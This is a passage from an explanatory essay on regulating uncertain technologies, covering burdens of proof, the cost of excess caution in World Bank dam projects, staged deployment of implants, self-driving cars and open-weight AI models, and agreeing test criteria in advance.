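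A comparison of this kind also depends on how sure the assessor has to be. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which an assessor is 90 percent confident that new software is no worse than the old. After 100,000 test runs without a failure, the assessor can claim a failure rate of about 1 in 8,800. A standard statistical test would support that claim after about 40,000 runs, so the remaining doubt greatly increases the testing needed. If the assessor were certain that the new software was no worse, the same 100,000 runs would support a claim of about 1 in 38,000, which would take 175,000 runs under the standard test.

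The American rule for most medical devices requires "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. It is the quickest of the three rules at getting new products to patients, but it can let faults in older devices carry over to new ones, as the pattern of recalls suggests. Small differences can also add up. If each of 20 successive versions were 5 percent riskier than the one before, too little to notice, the last would be about 2.7 times as risky as the original. A regulator could catch this by comparing each new version with the original as well as with the version before it.

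Whether wrongly approving a technology is worse than wrongly delaying it depends on the harm it could do. A light burden of proof makes sense for a device that patients can stop using, because the maker can correct a wrong approval. For an implant, a wrong approval may do far more harm than a year's delay.

### The cost of too much caution

The benefits lost through caution are easy to overlook, because people who would have gained from a rejected project seldom find out. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022) tried to measure these lost benefits in *Is there a net economic loss from employing reference class forecasting*, using 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed between 1975 and 2015. They found that reference class forecasting would have stopped both good and bad dams, and that the benefits lost would have exceeded the losses avoided.

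The likely reason is that planners' biggest mistakes were about benefits. Jenkins and colleagues found that errors in a project's estimated value correlated strongly with errors in its estimated benefits and only weakly with errors in its estimated costs. The usual forecasting method corrects only the costs. Suppose planners expect a dam to cost $100 million and produce $130 million in benefits. After they add 40 percent to the cost, the dam appears to lose $10 million, so they reject it. If it would have cost $127 million and produced $170 million in benefits, they have given up a net gain of $43 million.

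Several related studies found that dams can go far over budget and still be worth building:

- Awojobi and Jenkins (2015), in *Were the hydro dams financed by the World Bank*, studied 58 projects. Costs overran by 27 percent, but benefits were 1.5 times costs.
- *The Economic Performance of Hydropower Dams Supported by the World Bank Group* reports that 70 percent of the projects it studied went over budget and more than 80 percent were late. Together they still produced net benefits of more than half a trillion dollars by 2016.
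- Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023), in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, describe the Chukha dam in Bhutan, which cost 159 percent more than planned because of unexpected geological problems. Its benefits still exceeded its costs.

The "hiding hand" is the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them. If they had foreseen every problem, they would never have started some projects that turned out well. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins found this pattern in 33 percent of the dams they studied, with gains of $11.3 billion. In 21 percent, planners instead overestimated their ability to cope, with losses of $2.3 billion. But they also report that Flyvbjerg found the harmful pattern typical in a much larger sample of 2,062 infrastructure projects, so the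 result for dams may not hold elsewhere.

The World Bank had approved every dam in its portfolio, so these studies cannot show how the proposals it rejected would have performed. They also count a dam as a failure if it was worth less than it cost, which is very different from a dam bursting. The gains from the hiding hand exceeded the losses by about $9 billion, so one disaster on that scale would have cancelled the net gain. The evidence against caution is therefore strongest where the worst outcome is a limited loss. Even where the possible loss is not limited, a regulator who corrects a developer's optimism about risk should check the estimate of the benefits just as carefully.

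### Releasing in stages

Staged deployment can reduce both costs. The developer releases a system to a few people and extends the release only if the results are good. Suppose the regulator lets 1 percent of patients receive the implant that has a 5 percent risk. If harm rises in proportion to the number of patients, a failure at this stage would cost $10 million instead of $1 billion, so the expected harm would be $500,000. If this stage detects nine in ten bad implants, an implant that passes has about a 0.5 percent chance of being bad. Releasing it to everyone then has an expected harm of about $5 million, which is less than the cost of waiting another year.

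Traditional safety engineering assumes that the first unit on sale is already safe enough and will need no changes. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* proposes a weaker condition for releasing technology that nobody can fully test beforehand. The developer must show that the expected level of safety is acceptable, although the true level may be worse, and then use feedback after release to reduce the uncertainty quickly.

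Even approval after thorough checks can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima, and argues that risk estimates should include the chance of such a mistake. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) supposed that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have at most 1 accident in 10 million flights, but that the other 10 percent have 1 in 100. As with the replacement reactor system, a small doubt then accounts for almost all of a passenger's risk, which is about 1 in 1,000 per flight.

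After 500 safe flights, the risk on the next one is only about 7 in a million. But somebody has to be aboard the early flights, so the first stage should use people who understand the risk and have agreed to take it.

Arithmetic can help decide how quickly to expand after a good start. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) did the calculation for self-driving vehicles in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Suppose engineers are 92 percent confident before launch that a vehicle has no fault that could cause an accident. After any period of accident-free driving, they can be at least 95 percent confident that the next five times as much driving will also be free of accidents. Their confidence is lowest when the possible fault had about a 70 percent chance of causing no accident so far, but has only about a 17 percent chance of causing none over that longer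 period.

If the engineers have 82 percent confidence before launch, a safe trial justifies only as much further driving as the trial itself covered. To justify 100 times as much, they would need about 95 percent confidence beforehand, so the trial would have added almost nothing.

A growing fleet uses up this allowance quickly. In one example, five vehicles run safely for two years, which justifies another ten years at the same fleet size. If the operator then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet does that much driving in about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year instead keeps the margin above 15 months.

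These figures depend on the vehicles and their trips staying the same, so a major software update or a move to another city would weaken them. Bishop and colleagues also don't expect anyone to have substantial confidence that cars for ordinary public roads are free of such faults. The method suits vehicles with simpler jobs, such as heavy trucks in a mine.

Staging works much less well when harm is slow to appear. If the implant's faults take five years to show and the first stage lasts one, that stage might expose only one bad implant in ten. The risk would then fall from 5 percent to about 4.5 percent, and the expected harm of a full release would still be $45 million. Adding patients would not help much, because none of them would have had the implant long enough. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for side effects that appear only with time, however widely people use the technology.

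Staging also fails when the first stage can cause the full harm. If one escaped laboratory virus could start an epidemic, a small trial is no safer than a large one. In the regulator's example, the expected harm of the first stage would then be $50 million instead of $500,000.

AI models with open weights raise a similar problem. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy that the developer cannot recall. Before publishing them, the developer can give the model to people who would use it for defence, such as security teams. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this choice by weighing the yearly losses from delay against harm before and after release. If defenders take six months on average to put the model to use, a six-month head start gives each a 63 percent chance of being ready, under the paper's assumptions.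 A full year raises this to 86 percent, so the second six months adds only 23 percentage points. Other developers may also release something similar during the delay, which would reduce its value further.

### What to settle before the test

Both sides will find it easier to explain away a bad result if they never said what they expected. Before a test or a first stage begins, the regulator can ask each of them to answer in writing:

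| To the proponent | To the critic |
|---|---|
| Which past failures would the new oversight have stopped, and how? | Which past cases count, including the successes? |
| What result, and by what date, would show that it does not work? | What result would lower your estimate of the risk, and by how much? |
| What will you do if that happens, and who can make you do it? | What would you allow to go ahead if the test goes well? |
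| How long could a fault stay hidden, and could you still withdraw the system by then? | What would a delay cost, who would bear that cost, and what would anyone learn from it? |

A useful answer about results includes a number. Suppose the first stage covers 10,000 patients, and the developer expects one serious injury among them while the critic expects ten. They could agree in advance that five or more serious injuries would show that the oversight does not work. This rule would stop a good device less than 1 percent of the time if the developer is right, and would miss the problem about 3 percent of the time if the critic is right.

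The same calculation can show that a planned test is too small. If the critic is right, a test of 1,000 patients would produce only one injury on average, and there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing none.

They also need to agree on what counts as a failure. When a self-driving car's safety monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad recommend judging each decision by a rule that is fixed in advance and does not depend on the monitor's own score. If the car braked, analysts use the recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, though the reconstruction can be wrong.

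A commitment is worth little if the person who made it will later have good reasons to break it. A regulator who has threatened to ban a product may hesitate once thousands of people depend on it. Koh and Sanguanmoo studied this problem for firms that gain more than the public when a technology succeeds, or suffer less when it fails. They recommend a cap on how fast a firm can expand, which the regulator raises or holds as evidence comes in. In their model, the cap gives the public the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately knows. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon. If a firm expands more slowly than the cap allows, the public does at least as well, because the firm may be holding back in case bad news arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how high the cap should be, who should set it and how anyone would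 enforce it.
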